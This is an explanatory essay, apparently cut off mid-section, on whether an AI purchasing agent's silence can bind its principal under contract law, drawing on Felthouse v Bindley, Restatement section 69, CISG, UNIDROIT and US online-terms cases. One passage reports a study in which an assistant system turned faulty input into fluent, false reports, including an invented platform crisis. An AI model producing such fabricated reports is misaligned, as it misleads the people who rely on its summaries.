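# When an AI agent's inaction should and should not count as agreement

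## What does it mean for an AI agent to stay silent?

AI agents are software systems, built on AI models, that act for someone else, such as by buying goods, negotiating prices or accepting terms. When an agent does not respond to a proposal, the sender may want to treat its silence as agreement, and the person or firm behind the agent may learn of the deal only when the invoice arrives. Courts have long had rules for people who leave offers unanswered, but those rules are harder to apply to AI agents because an agent can fail to answer for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants.

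Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, sorts agents by how much their users delegate to them. At the lowest level, the agent fills a shopping cart or drafts a reply, then waits for the user's explicit approval. At the next level, it handles routine jobs alone, such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs for the user under a permission that others can verify. At the highest, it runs a whole chain of steps, from comparing prices to forwarding the invoice. Inaction matters more at higher levels. If no one confirms a shopping cart, nothing is bought, but when an agent handles renewals, it may be the only one to read a renewal notice.

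The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a human, a firm or another firm's agent. Lawyers took the words "agent" and "principal" from dealings between people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the American definition, in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, with power to change their legal position. Computer scientists use "agent" for a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own. Desai and Riedl hold that AI agents are "fundamentally software", and Rida adds that an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot be a defendant. So asking whether the agent agreed is shorthand for asking whether the agreement binds the principal. Attribution is the legal step that treats what an AI agent does as the act of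 its principal. A mandate is the principal's advance authorisation, stating what the agent may agree to and within what limits. Rida gives the example of a digital certificate stating that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y.

Our example throughout is a firm that uses an AI agent to handle its purchasing. A supplier messages the agent to say that its contract with the firm will renew at a higher price unless the firm objects within 48 hours. The 48 hours pass, and neither the agent nor anyone else at the firm replies.

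### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

Most legal systems analyse contract formation as an offer followed by an acceptance. *Formation and Authority of Agents*, a chapter of the model rules for international commercial contracts published by the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT, defines both. An offer is a proposal that is definite enough for a bare acceptance to complete the deal and that shows an intention to be bound if the other side accepts. An acceptance is a statement or other conduct that indicates assent. Acknowledging receipt or expressing interest is not enough, so an automatic "message received" from a purchasing agent would not be an acceptance under these rules. Much the same analysis applies to changes to an existing contract. Perales Viscasillas explains in *Modification and Termination of the Contract (Art. 29 CISG)* that under the CISG, the United Nations convention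 on international sales, the rules on silence in response to a first offer also govern silence in response to a proposed modification.

Assent here means words or conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement, not a state of mind. CALI's *Contract Formation*, a chapter of an American casebook, describes how courts looked for a "meeting of the minds" for centuries and later turned to outward signs. In its account, the 1981 Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law, required only "a manifestation of mutual assent". Lord Clarke stated the same test for the UK Supreme Court in *RTS Flexible Systems Ltd v Molkerei Alois Muller Gmbh and Company Kg* (2010). Whether a contract exists depends on what the parties communicated "by words or conduct", not on their "subjective state of mind".

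In the standard American teaching case, a court applied the test to enforce a sale that the seller had meant as a joke. According to Open Casebook's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (2023), Lucy and Zehmer were drinking in a bar when Zehmer agreed to sell Lucy a farm, in one signed sentence on the back of a bar receipt. Zehmer did not tell Lucy he was joking. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Lucy v. Zehmer* reprints the passage in which the judges looked to a person's outward expression and set aside any "secret and unexpressed intention".

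A test of this kind suits software because it doesn't require showing that the machine has a mind. UNIDROIT describes a car maker and a parts supplier who set up a system that automatically orders components when stocks run low. The orders bind both firms, although no person took part in them, because the firms agreed to operate the system. American drafters reached a similar result for electronic contracts by finding the necessary intention in "the programming and use of the machine", as the law blogger profhoffman points out. In all of these examples, though, a person or a machine acted. When there is no response, the observer has no outward sign to interpret and has to rely on the circumstances, such as the two sides' earlier agreements and past dealings.

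### Four things people call inaction

In the simplest kind of silence, the recipient of a proposal neither replies nor acts. UNIDROIT's rule is that "silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance", and UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, reprints the same sentence from article 18 of the CISG. UNIDROIT reasons that because the sender chose to start the exchange, the recipient may accept, refuse or ignore the offer. The words "in itself" leave room for exceptions, such as when the parties agreed beforehand that silence would count as acceptance.

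Failing to opt out by a deadline looks the same from outside, but in this case the proposal comes with a rule about what silence will mean. Under a default-accept rule, a proposal takes effect unless someone objects in time, while under a default-reject rule, it lapses unless someone accepts in time. The same silence leads to opposite results under the two rules, so it matters who set the rule. In the running example, the supplier wrote "unless the firm objects" into its own message, but a similar clause could also appear in the original contract both firms signed, or in a statute.

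A pre-ticked box is different again because the buyer does act, but not on the term in question. When the buyer presses "place order", the seller's tick beside "renew automatically" is submitted with the order. The act can be even less connected to the term when software fills in the form, because a web form ordinarily submits a ticked box with the rest of the page, whether or not the program has examined it.

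Continuing to use a service after the provider announces new terms is conduct, not silence. Conduct is an act, such as using a service or paying, from which an observer may infer assent. In *Commentary On The International Sales Law*, Bianca and Bonell (1987) write that a seller has no reason to infer agreement from a buyer's mere silence, but that a buyer who also treats the delivered goods as their own may have accepted. The distinction is easy to blur. For example, Trans-Lex, a University of Cologne collection of principles of transnational commercial law, lists starting to perform among the situations in which silence binds, even though its commentary separates silence from acceptance by performance.

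An English case decided by the House of Lords in 1877 shows why courts treat conduct differently from silence. A coal supplier filled in the blanks of a draft agreement, added the name of an arbitrator, wrote "approved" on it and returned it to the Metropolitan Railway, whose agent put it in a file and did nothing more. The two companies then ordered and delivered coal on the draft's terms. The Lords held that this trading formed a contract and that filing the draft had not been enough to form one. A buyer who orders and pays for coal usually wants it, whereas people leave documents in files for many reasons. The buyer has also received coal for which the seller expects payment.

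Conduct can show agreement only if it fits the new terms better than the old ones. If the old contract has a month left, accepting deliveries during that month fits either price equally well. Conduct can also be automatic, as when a separate program pays the first invoice at the higher price while the purchasing agent stays silent. The running example includes no such payment and no further order, only the unanswered message.

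The law firm FBT Gibbons lists a click, a ticked box and continued use after notice as acts that courts can readily recognise, and argues that AI agents make assent "harder to locate". A user may give an instruction weeks before the agent picks a seller, and the terms may appear only at the moment of purchase. FBT Gibbons is discussing agents that complete a purchase. Assent is even harder to locate when an agent stays silent, because there is no final click and the last human act may have been switching the agent on.

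### Three cases

In the first case, an agent is silent towards an outside party, as the purchasing agent is towards the supplier. The supplier knows what it sent and when, but usually knows little about the software at the other end.

In the second, both sides use agents. The supplier's own agent may write the renewal notice and then record 48 hours without a reply as consent, without a person at either firm noticing. Agents already deal with each other. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* describes a trial in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude models posted listings, traded counter-offers and struck deals for the people they represented. They negotiated in ordinary language with no pre-built protocol, so an unanswered counter-offer had no meaning fixed by a protocol. Anthropic also secretly gave some participants a weaker model than others. Users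 of the stronger model completed about two more deals on average, which suggests that principals can be disadvantaged by an agent's limits without knowing about them.

The third case is a human who is silent towards their own agent. The purchasing agent asks a manager whether to accept the new price, and the manager does not answer. Neither has made the other an offer, so the issue is whether the manager's silence widens the mandate the agent already has. This case can also cause the first one. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) explains that agent software can pause a task indefinitely until a person approves the next step. If the manager is on holiday, the agent waits and the supplier hears nothing.

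### Why an agent may send nothing when nobody decided anything

An agent of this kind is typically a program that sends requests to an AI model, often one that another company runs. Those requests can fail for several reasons. Anthropic's documentation lists separate errors for an account that has hit its rate limit (a cap on use), an internal fault, a request that timed out and a service that is temporarily overloaded. Anthropic's standard software kit retries such failures twice by default. If the retries also fail and the firm's programmers haven't planned for that, the supplier's message goes unanswered. Firms that run open-source models on their own machines face other failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that crashes made up 61.1% of the failures that users reported, and it gives an example of a process that becomes completely unresponsive without an error message.

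The model may be working while the message waits in a queue. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) examined more than 40,000 problem reports from six widely used agent systems. In one report, background tasks took up all the available capacity and blocked a high-priority user message for over six hours. In another, helper processes kept their places after finishing their work, and later requests queued until a person intervened. In a third, a runaway loop in one agent used up a shared rate limit and affected every other agent in the system. These individual reports show that such delays happen, but not how often.

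Lost context is harder to notice from inside the firm, because the agent may go on working normally afterwards. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and She cites an agent that lost all memory of its conversations and ongoing tasks when that limit was exceeded. Mastouri and colleagues studied a related problem in 433 open-source agent systems. Such systems commonly run inside containers, which are packages of software that the operating platform may stop and replace at any time. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep conversations, paused tasks or memories, 99 would lose them in a restart and 110 would lose them in a replacement. When the researchers triggered such events on 12 systems, 14 of the 16 violations they had predicted caused real failures. All the systems used one framework, LangGraph, and the figures may not apply to commercial products. But a purchasing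 agent built this way could read the supplier's message, set it aside to compare prices, and lose all record of it during a routine update.

An agent can stay silent even when every component works as intended. A spam filter or a screen for malicious instructions may remove the message before the model reads it. The agent may be authorized only to reorder at current prices, in which case it may lack the authority to accept or refuse the new price. Or the task may have ended. For example, the firm may have started the agent in March to compare quotes, and by June no program is reading messages sent to the address the supplier kept.

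The firm may not notice within 48 hours either. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 hidden failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone caught them. A person looking at the system's output discovered about 70% of them, while automatic checks mostly reported no problems. Wu studied a single system and counted only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the range shows how long such failures can last, not how common they are. In four incidents, the system turned faulty input into fluent, false reports. One was an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that the model had invented from a captured error page. A manager who relies on an agent's daily summary could likewise read a reassuring account of purchasing on the day the supplier's deadline expires.

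### The person who reads an offer and ignores it

People often communicate by staying silent. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026), a study of how well AI models understand non-verbal replies, treats silence between people as deliberate, often implying rejection after a request and typically indicating avoidance after a sensitive question. A purchasing manager who opens the supplier's message, finds the price absurd and closes it again has made a decision, which UNIDROIT's freedom to ignore an offer protects. But an agent that is silent because its request timed out hasn't decided anything.

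The contrast is not absolute, because people lose letters and fall ill, and an agent may read an offer, weigh it and leave it unanswered on purpose. The supplier sees the same silence each time. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that a group of programs with no shared clock and no limit on delays cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement if even one may stop without warning. In such a system, no program can tell whether another has crashed or is just running slowly, and Chandra and Toueg trace the impossibility to that difficulty in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. The supplier does have a clock and can stop waiting after 48 hours, but the clock cannot show whether the agent crashed, is paused until a manager approves, or read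 the message and let the deadline pass.

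## When does contract law treat silence as acceptance?

A person who ignores an offer has generally not accepted it, even if the offer says that silence will count as acceptance. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, an American treatise from around 1920, takes the reason from a New Hampshire court. If an offer could turn silence into acceptance, the recipient would have to refuse every unwanted proposal or risk being bound by it. The recipient would have to read each message, track its deadline and reply, while the sender would pay only for postage. A supplier's AI agent can now send the same renewal notice to thousands of firms at almost no expense.

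### A horse, an uncle and a nephew

The leading English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1862. Paul Felthouse, a London builder, believed he had bought a horse from his nephew John for £30, but John believed the price was 30 guineas (£31 10s). In January 1861 the uncle offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John didn't reply. Nearly eight weeks later he auctioned his farm stock. He had told the auctioneer, Bindley, that the horse was already sold, but Bindley forgot and sold it to another buyer for £33. The uncle sued Bindley for conversion, which means treating another person's property as one's own. To win, he had to show that he owned the horse before the auction.

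The judges found that he did not. Willes accepted that the nephew "in his own mind" wanted his uncle to have the horse at that price, but he had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself. The uncle had no right to impose a sale that the nephew could escape only by writing a refusal. The nephew wrote after the auction, describing the horse as "the one I sold to you". Willes thought this letter was probably the nephew's first acceptance, and it came too late to affect the auctioneer.

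Critics object that the rule exists to protect people who don't want the deal, and this nephew did want it. He had even told the auctioneer to keep the horse out of the sale, and the uncle had said that he needed no reply. On this view, the court used a protection meant for the nephew to defeat a bargain that both men wanted. But the uncle did not know about the nephew's instruction, whereas in the railway coal case of 1877 each company could see the other ordering and delivering. It also mattered that the uncle was suing an outsider. Keating, who agreed with Willes, remarked that a dispute between uncle and nephew would probably have caused "some difficulty".

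English lawyers still disagree about how far to take the rule that silence is not acceptance. In *Offeree silence and contractual agreement*, Austen-Baker (2006) defends a strict form of the rule, rejecting any "duty to speak" and concluding that an offeree can accept only by conduct. But in *Rust v Abbey Life* (1979), the Court of Appeal was willing to infer acceptance from a customer's failure, for seven months, to reject a proposed insurance policy.

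### When the silence was someone's own idea

The uncle's lawyer asked the court whether the uncle could have refused the horse after writing such a letter. The judges did not need to answer, and teachers still set the problem. In Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Guidance on questions in the book*, Yorick writes that he will assume he has bought Xavier's vintage car unless he hears otherwise. He then changes his mind and sends an email saying so, but it never arrives. Meanwhile, Xavier has withdrawn the car from an auction, and its market price has collapsed. The reason for the general rule doesn't help Yorick, because nobody tried to bind him by his silence. But Willes said that the uncle could withdraw his offer at any time before acceptance, and if silence can never be acceptance, Yorick remains free.

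The recipient of an offer can also be the one who proposes that silence will count as acceptance. In *Re Selectmove Ltd* (Gibson, 1993), the managing director of a company that owed back taxes offered to pay off the arrears at £1,000 a month. By the director's account, the tax collector said that he needed his superiors' approval and would come back if the proposal was unacceptable. The director heard nothing for 12 weeks, and then the tax authority demanded the full amount. Gibson saw no reason in principle why silence should not amount to acceptance when the recipient has said that it will, because the recipient has then undertaken to speak up if he does not want the deal. But he did not decide the point. The company lost partly because the collector had no authority to accept the offer, and his superiors had done nothing to suggest that his silence could commit them.

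A purchasing agent could recreate those facts by automatically replying, "I have forwarded this to my manager and will respond only if there is a problem." The agent would then have promised the supplier to speak up, but it would also have revealed that it could not decide. Gibson's reasoning suggests that the manager's silence towards the agent would not make up for the agent's lack of authority, since the supplier has heard nothing from anyone who has it.

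### Taking services without objecting

Section 69 of the 1981 Restatement gives American courts a more detailed list of exceptions. Under one, silence counts as acceptance when a person takes the benefit of services after a reasonable chance to refuse them and with reason to know that the provider expects payment. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a carpenter who points out your collapsing porch, says he is a professional between jobs, and offers to fix it. If you say nothing and he does the work, you owe his usual fee. Context can remove the expectation of payment, and Williston notes that courts do not usually infer a promise to pay a close relative who helps out at home.

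This exception applies fairly easily to an AI agent. Suppose a logistics firm starts sending the purchasing agent daily forecasts of delivery delays, marked with a monthly price, and the agent uses them to time its orders for six weeks. The purchasing firm has benefited from the forecasts and could have refused them. The test is "reason to know", so the logistics firm need not prove that any employee noticed the price, as long as the law treats information the agent received as received by the purchasing firm.

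If the agent had crashed on the first day, the forecasts would have gone unread and the firm would have gained nothing. The case is harder if the agent could still read forecasts but not send messages, because the firm would have benefited from the service while its agent could not refuse it. Whether the firm still had a reasonable opportunity to reject the service would then depend on whether a person could have stepped in.

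### An offer that invites silence

Under Section 69, silence also counts as acceptance if the offeror has said it will and the recipient, in staying silent, "intends to accept the offer". In the textbook's example, a friend who has left her car in your garage offers to sell it to you for $4,000 and says she will assume you accept unless she hears from you. Your silence creates a contract if you mean it as a yes, but not if you stay silent because you don't want the car.

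Williston argued for this exception before the courts had formally stated it. Courts already accepted that refraining from an act could complete a bargain when the other side had requested it, and he saw no reason to treat refraining from speech differently. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn objected that giving effect to a hidden intention was "almost lewd" in a system built on outward signs. Braucher, who led the drafting, reports the remark in *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement* and explains that the drafters kept the exception anyway. Their commentary follows another of Llewellyn's suggestions by recognising that courts sometimes hold one party to a deal when they would not hold the other. In the horse case, the exception would let the nephew enforce the sale against his uncle, because the uncle invited silence and the nephew intended to accept.

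An offeror has a harder time enforcing silence as acceptance. In *Land v. IU Credit Union* (Goff, 2023), the Indiana Supreme Court adopted section 69 in a dispute much like our running example. The credit union sent Tonia Land an addendum to her account agreement that let either side require arbitration and barred class actions. It gave her 30 days to opt out in writing. She did nothing, and later brought a class action over overdraft fees. The court held that the posted notice was reasonable, because the first page of a two-page bank statement mentioned the addendum in bold capitals, but that she had not accepted. The credit union's own statement that silence would bind her was not enough, and it had no evidence that she intended to agree. Her continued use of the account did not show acceptance either, because customers who opted out could also keep using their accounts.

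Massa dissented because he thought the opt-out was easy to use and feared that the ruling would disrupt companies with many customers, "from Netflix to Citibank". On rehearing in 2024, the Indiana Supreme Court confirmed the result in *Land v. IU Credit Union* but left room for a different standard for contracts between businesses and consumers. According to The Indiana Lawyer, Arizona's highest court had already adopted a separate consumer rule for ongoing relationships that either side can end at will. Within months, Indiana's legislature passed a statute on changes to deposit accounts, in force from July 2024. *New Indiana Law Will Clarify How Financial Institutions May Make Changes* (Ashton, Goodknight and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a direct response to the case. Legislatures can therefore replace the default rule in section 69 for particular industries.

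### What "intends to accept" can mean for software

If nobody at the firm has read an offer, the best place to look for an intention to accept it is the agent's mandate. Suppose the firm has told its agent to let renewals go through without a reply whenever the price rises by less than 5%. A notice arrives with a 3% rise, and the agent checks it against the limit and stays silent. The firm decided beforehand how to handle offers of this kind, so its intention covers this one even though no employee saw it. American drafters treated electronic contracts similarly, finding intention in the programming and use of a machine. According to the Restatement's commentary, as Goff quotes it, the case for acceptance is strongest when the recipient has relied substantially on the deal or has "objectively manifested" an intention to accept, even without telling the offeror. A written instruction to the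 agent is good evidence that the firm has manifested that intention.

The evidence is weaker if the firm gave no instruction about renewals. The agent's records might show that it compared prices, judged the offer a good one and entered the new figure in next year's budget. Like the nephew's message to the auctioneer, these steps make sense only if there is a deal, and the other side cannot see them. But the nephew was speaking for himself, whereas a court would have to attribute the agent's conclusion to the firm before it could treat a note in the agent's log as the firm's intention.

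When a request times out, there is no conduct to attribute to anyone. Under section 19 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Assent* reprints, a failure to act can show assent only if the party intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer agreement from it. A crash does not meet this test because no one intended it. In the English case *Allied Marine Ltd v Vale do Rio Doce SA (The Leonidas D)* (1985), Lord Justice Robert Goff made a related point about a party that had supposedly given up its legal rights by doing nothing. He found it hard to see how silence and inaction could be "anything but equivocal".

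This exception also creates a risk of opportunism, because whether a contract exists depends on the recipient's intention, and the recipient holds most of the evidence. If market prices rise after the deadline, the firm can produce a log in which its agent approved the offer. If they fall, it can say that the agent never finished considering it. A human manager can also lie about past intentions, but an agent may write many working notes about a single proposal, some favourable and some not, and the firm could choose the ones that suit it. An instruction dated before the offer is much harder to select after the fact.

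### Past dealings and a duty to answer

A third exception in section 69 applies when earlier dealings, or other circumstances, make it reasonable to expect the recipient to say so if they don't accept. The classic case is *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co* (1893), which Holmes decided for the highest court of Massachusetts. Hobbs sent eelskins to a whip maker, which kept them for some months without responding. The skins were destroyed, and the company refused to pay. A stranger could not have created a debt this way, but Hobbs had sent skins four or five times before, and the company had accepted and paid for them. The company also had what amounted to a standing offer to take skins more than 22 inches long. It therefore had a duty to act when more arrived, and a jury could treat its silence, together with its keeping the skins for an unreasonable time, as acceptance.

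Holmes based the result on the broad principle that conduct which signals assent counts as assent, "whatever may have been the actual state of mind of the party", so the company did not need to have intended to buy. Past dealings are therefore a greater risk to an AI agent's principal than an offer that merely invites acceptance by silence, because the principal cannot escape the contract by proving that its agent never formed a view on the offer.

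Silence can bind sellers as well. In March 1917 a travelling salesman took an order from Holloway's country store in Tennessee for goods including 50 barrels of meal. Under its terms, the seller's Memphis office had to accept the order, and Holloway could not cancel it. The salesman returned about once a week but never mentioned the order. After 60 days, with prices up by about half, Holloway asked for delivery and learned that the seller had not accepted. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, Lansden (1919) held that the delay itself was an acceptance. Otherwise, a seller could solicit orders, hold its customers to them, and wait to see whether prices made the contract worth having.

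That reasoning does not depend on why the seller kept quiet. An AI sales agent might solicit an order that the customer cannot withdraw, then pass it to an approval program that has stopped running. The customer would be stuck as Holloway was, and the seller would have the same chance to profit from the delay. Whether a delay is unreasonable is a question of fact, and a court might allow much less than 60 days for a response from a system that normally confirms orders in seconds.

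Section 19 is hard to reconcile with this result because the seller did not intend its program to stop. A court could resolve the conflict by looking at the seller's conduct instead of the program's. The seller chose to take orders through an automated channel and to leave it unattended, and as Braucher observes, under the objective theory a person "can agree by negligently appearing to agree". Under Section 19, such a contract may be voidable for mistake.

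### Do thousands of automated orders count as past dealings?

Four or five earlier shipments were enough in *Hobbs*, so the number of past orders matters less than what happened in them. In *Land*, the credit union pointed to an earlier agreement that Land had accepted online by clicking "Accept". The court replied that this history suggested that a positive act was needed. LexPlug's *Vogt v. Madden* summarises a similar ruling about a tenant who told his landlord that he planned to farm the land for another year. The landlord did not answer, but he had agreed out loud in each of the two previous years, so the court found no practice of agreeing by silence.

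On this reasoning, if a purchasing agent has sent explicit confirmation 5,000 times and then says nothing, a supplier has more reason to suspect a fault than to infer consent. The supplier has more reason to infer consent if the agent has regularly left shipments unanswered and the firm has kept and paid for the goods. The case for consent is stronger still if the agent has always rejected unsuitable offers within seconds, because a supplier could then reasonably read silence as approval. LexPlug's *Ammons v. Wilson & Co* describes a seller that had always shipped a customer's orders within a week and then said nothing about one for 12 days. The court sent the case to a jury to decide whether the delay was an acceptance.

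The earlier silences must also have concerned the same kind of proposal as the new one. The whip maker had a known standard for eelskins, and the jury found that the disputed ones met it. If a firm's agent has silently accepted 5,000 shipments at the list price, the supplier has grounds to send another at that price, but much weaker grounds to treat silence as agreement to a price rise, a longer commitment or an arbitration clause.

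A large number of past orders also deserves less weight when the orders are automated, because 5,000 of them may follow from one setting that an employee chose years ago, while a human buyer who keeps five shipments has usually made five decisions. The supplier can answer that it needs only a reasonable expectation, and that consistent behaviour creates one whatever the cause. This is persuasive as long as the system stays the same. But if the firm replaces its AI model, the new agent may ignore messages that the old one would have refused, and the supplier has no way to know about the change. Since the firm does know, it is better placed to warn the supplier that the old pattern no longer holds.

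When both sides use agents, a practice could develop without any person choosing it. The supplier's agent may record that unanswered notices lead to payment, while the buyer's system pays each invoice that matches a delivery. Holmes's principle can apply even if neither firm was thinking about acceptance. But the test in section 69 is what is reasonable to expect, and a court might hesitate to infer a duty to speak from a pattern that neither firm had reason to notice.

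### Using the goods as one's own

Under the last part of section 69, as given in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), a recipient who does anything inconsistent with the offeror's ownership of offered goods must take them on the offered terms, unless those terms are "manifestly unreasonable". If the act wrongs the offeror, it counts as an acceptance only if the offeror ratifies it. Opening a crate to inspect the contents would not normally be enough, but selling the contents would. A good deal of older law goes further and treats simply keeping the goods as assent. Williston cites cases in which readers had to pay for newspapers they continued to receive after a subscription ended, though modern statutes on unordered goods have changed the position for consumers.

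With AI agents, the person or program that uses the goods may have no connection to the one that stayed silent. Suppose the supplier sends 200 extra parts with a note of their price. The purchasing agent is offline, but the warehouse system scans the parts into stock and the factory fits them to its products the next day. The firm has treated the parts as its own, so the purchasing agent's silence hardly matters. The limit on unreasonable terms gives the firm some protection, for example if the stated price was ten times the usual one. A firm that wants more protection could have its warehouse system set aside any delivery that does not match an order.

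### International rules and the German letter of confirmation

Silence is not "in itself" acceptance under article 18(1) of the CISG or article 2.1.6 of UNIDROIT's principles. Under both, a practice between the parties or a usage of their trade can make it acceptance.

UNIDROIT's commentary gives one example in which silence is not acceptance and another in which it is. In the first, a wine supply contract is about to expire, and one party proposes conditions for renewal, adding that it will assume agreement if it hears nothing by the end of November. The other party finds the conditions unacceptable and does not reply. No new contract is formed, and the old one expires. In the second, a wine supplier has regularly filled a customer's orders without confirming them. The customer places a large order for the New Year, and the supplier neither replies nor delivers. The supplier is in breach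 because the parties' past practice made its silence an acceptance. The second example is close to section 69's exception for past dealings, but neither set of rules has a general equivalent of the American exception for cases where the offer invites acceptance by silence and the recipient privately intends to accept.

German commercial law goes further when one merchant sends another a letter recording what they agreed in negotiations, often held by telephone. If the recipient does not object promptly, the contract stands on the letter's terms, even if they differ somewhat from what the parties said. The rule grew out of commercial custom and rests on the idea that merchants read their post and correct mistakes. It does not apply if the sender misstates the deal in bad faith, or if the letter differs so much from the negotiations that no one could expect the recipient to agree. In an international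 sale under the UN convention, the German rule applies only if it qualifies as a practice or usage that binds both parties.

This rule is risky for a firm that lets an AI agent handle its correspondence. German courts generally ask whether the letter reached the recipient's business, not whether anyone there read it. A manager might agree a price by telephone and assume the agent will deal with the paperwork. If the supplier's letter of confirmation contains a higher price and the agent's request times out, the firm may have to pay it, even though neither the manager nor the agent considered it. However, the letter has to follow real negotiations, so labelling a new offer a "confirmation" is not enough.

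### The renewal notice

In the running example, the firm has not accepted the higher price if the supplier's 48-hour notice is the only basis for acceptance. The supplier could not impose a duty to answer, and UNIDROIT's principles lead to the same result, as the wine example shows. Section 69 would require evidence that the firm intended to accept, and an agent crashing or losing the message is not such evidence. The German rule does not apply either, because the message proposes a new price rather than confirming earlier talks.

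Deliveries and payments under the existing contract do not change this. Park (2025), in *Sudakow v. CleanChoice Energy, Inc*, rejected an electricity company's claim that a customer had accepted new terms by paying her monthly bills. The company had posted the terms after she signed up, and she paid because her original agreement required it. Once the old contract has expired, though, the firm can no longer explain its conduct that way. If it keeps taking parts that the supplier offers only at the new price and uses them in its products, it has probably accepted that price by its conduct.

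Past renewals could also make the silence binding. If the supplier has sent similar notices for three years, and each time the firm said nothing and paid the increase, the supplier can argue that it reasonably expected the firm to object this time if it disagreed. The argument is weaker if earlier notices allowed 30 days to object instead of 48 hours, or if a manager approved each renewal by email.

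The original contract may already settle whether silence counts as acceptance. If it provides for renewal unless one side objects, the firm agreed to that rule when it signed, and its silence triggers an existing term. But the clause must cover what the supplier did. A clause that renews the contract on the same terms does not authorise a price rise. In *Land*, the agreement allowed the credit union to change its terms but did not state that silence and continued use would count as acceptance of a change.

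The firm may want the silence to count as acceptance. Suppose the market price jumps on the third day and the supplier regrets its offer. In an American court, the firm could hold the supplier to the renewal by showing that its agent stayed silent under a standing instruction to accept such increases. In England, the answer is uncertain because of the doubt Keating expressed in 1862. If the agent had crashed, the firm would have no acceptance to rely on, but the supplier could discover the crash only from the firm's records.

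## Does using a website or app amount to accepting its terms?

In the United States, a person can accept a website's terms by using the site, but only if the company gave reasonable notice of the terms and the person did something that clearly signalled agreement. Users in these cases are rarely silent like Tonia Land, who ignored her credit union's addendum. They click, type and pay, and the company argues that by doing one of those things they also accepted a document they may never have opened. A purchasing agent that orders parts through a supplier's web portal does much the same, and the portal will usually link to the supplier's terms.

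Most of the recent decisions concern arbitration clauses. A customer starts a class action, the company replies that its terms require private arbitration, and the court has to decide whether the customer agreed to them. The company has to prove that the customer did. The answer matters for other terms too, because federal law forbids courts to treat arbitration clauses worse than the rest of a contract. In the Fourth Circuit's *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream, Inc.* (2025), the customers conceded that their argument, if it succeeded, would free them from the rest of the terms too.

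### Four ways of presenting terms

American courts sort online terms by what the user has to do. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, described four types. With a scrollwrap, the user must scroll through the full terms before clicking to agree. With a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks a button whose only purpose is to show agreement, without necessarily having read the terms. With a sign-in wrap, the user clicks for another purpose, such as signing up or paying, and a nearby sentence links to the terms and indicates that the click will accept them. With a browsewrap, the company posts its terms somewhere on the site and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them.

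Courts routinely enforce clickwraps and scrollwraps, and they consistently refuse to enforce browsewraps against people who did not know about the terms. They are more likely to enforce a browsewrap against someone who did know. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the court ruled against a firm whose software kept querying a database after the firm had seen its conditions. Sign-in wraps fall between clickwraps and browsewraps, and most of the litigation is about them.

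The labels are imprecise. In *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, the internet law scholar Goldman (2025) notes that the court's definitions differ from those it gave in 2014, and calls the classification "trash". Judge Bybee, who dissented in *Chabolla*, called one design that his court had approved a sign-in wrap, another a browsewrap and a third a hybrid, although all three displayed a notice that pressing a particular button meant agreeing to the terms.

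### Notice and assent

If a user actually knows about the terms, the company needs no other proof of notice. Otherwise, courts ask whether the user was on inquiry notice, meaning the circumstances would have led a reasonably careful person to look for the terms and read them. The company then has to show that the site gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms and that the user took some action that "unambiguously manifests" assent to them.

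Whether notice is conspicuous depends partly on design, such as the text's size, colour and distance from the button. It also depends on the transaction. Someone who opens an account and enters a card number should expect the relationship to have some rules, while someone who makes a single purchase or starts a free trial has less reason to look for them.

The test grew out of cases about terms that users had not noticed. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people clicked a button to download free software, and the only mention of licence terms was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found no agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had put a link to its terms on every page, and the Ninth Circuit held that a visible link was not enough without something to prompt the buyer to open it.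 The court said consumers "cannot be expected to ferret out hyperlinks" to terms they have no reason to suspect will bind them, and it repeated the passage in *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023).

Companies did better when they tied the terms to a particular act. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), Uber stated during sign-up that users agreed to the terms by creating an account. The Second Circuit held that a reasonable user would understand that pressing "Register" created an account. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the company put the words "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" in tiny grey type near a button that read "This is correct, Continue!" The Ninth Circuit rejected both the design and the wording, and said the company could easily have fixed the wording by stating that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing.

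### ClassPass and the button marked "Continue"

Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020 from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. Before paying, she went through three screens that mentioned the Terms of Use. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms. When it started again a little over a year later, she sued under the state's consumer laws.

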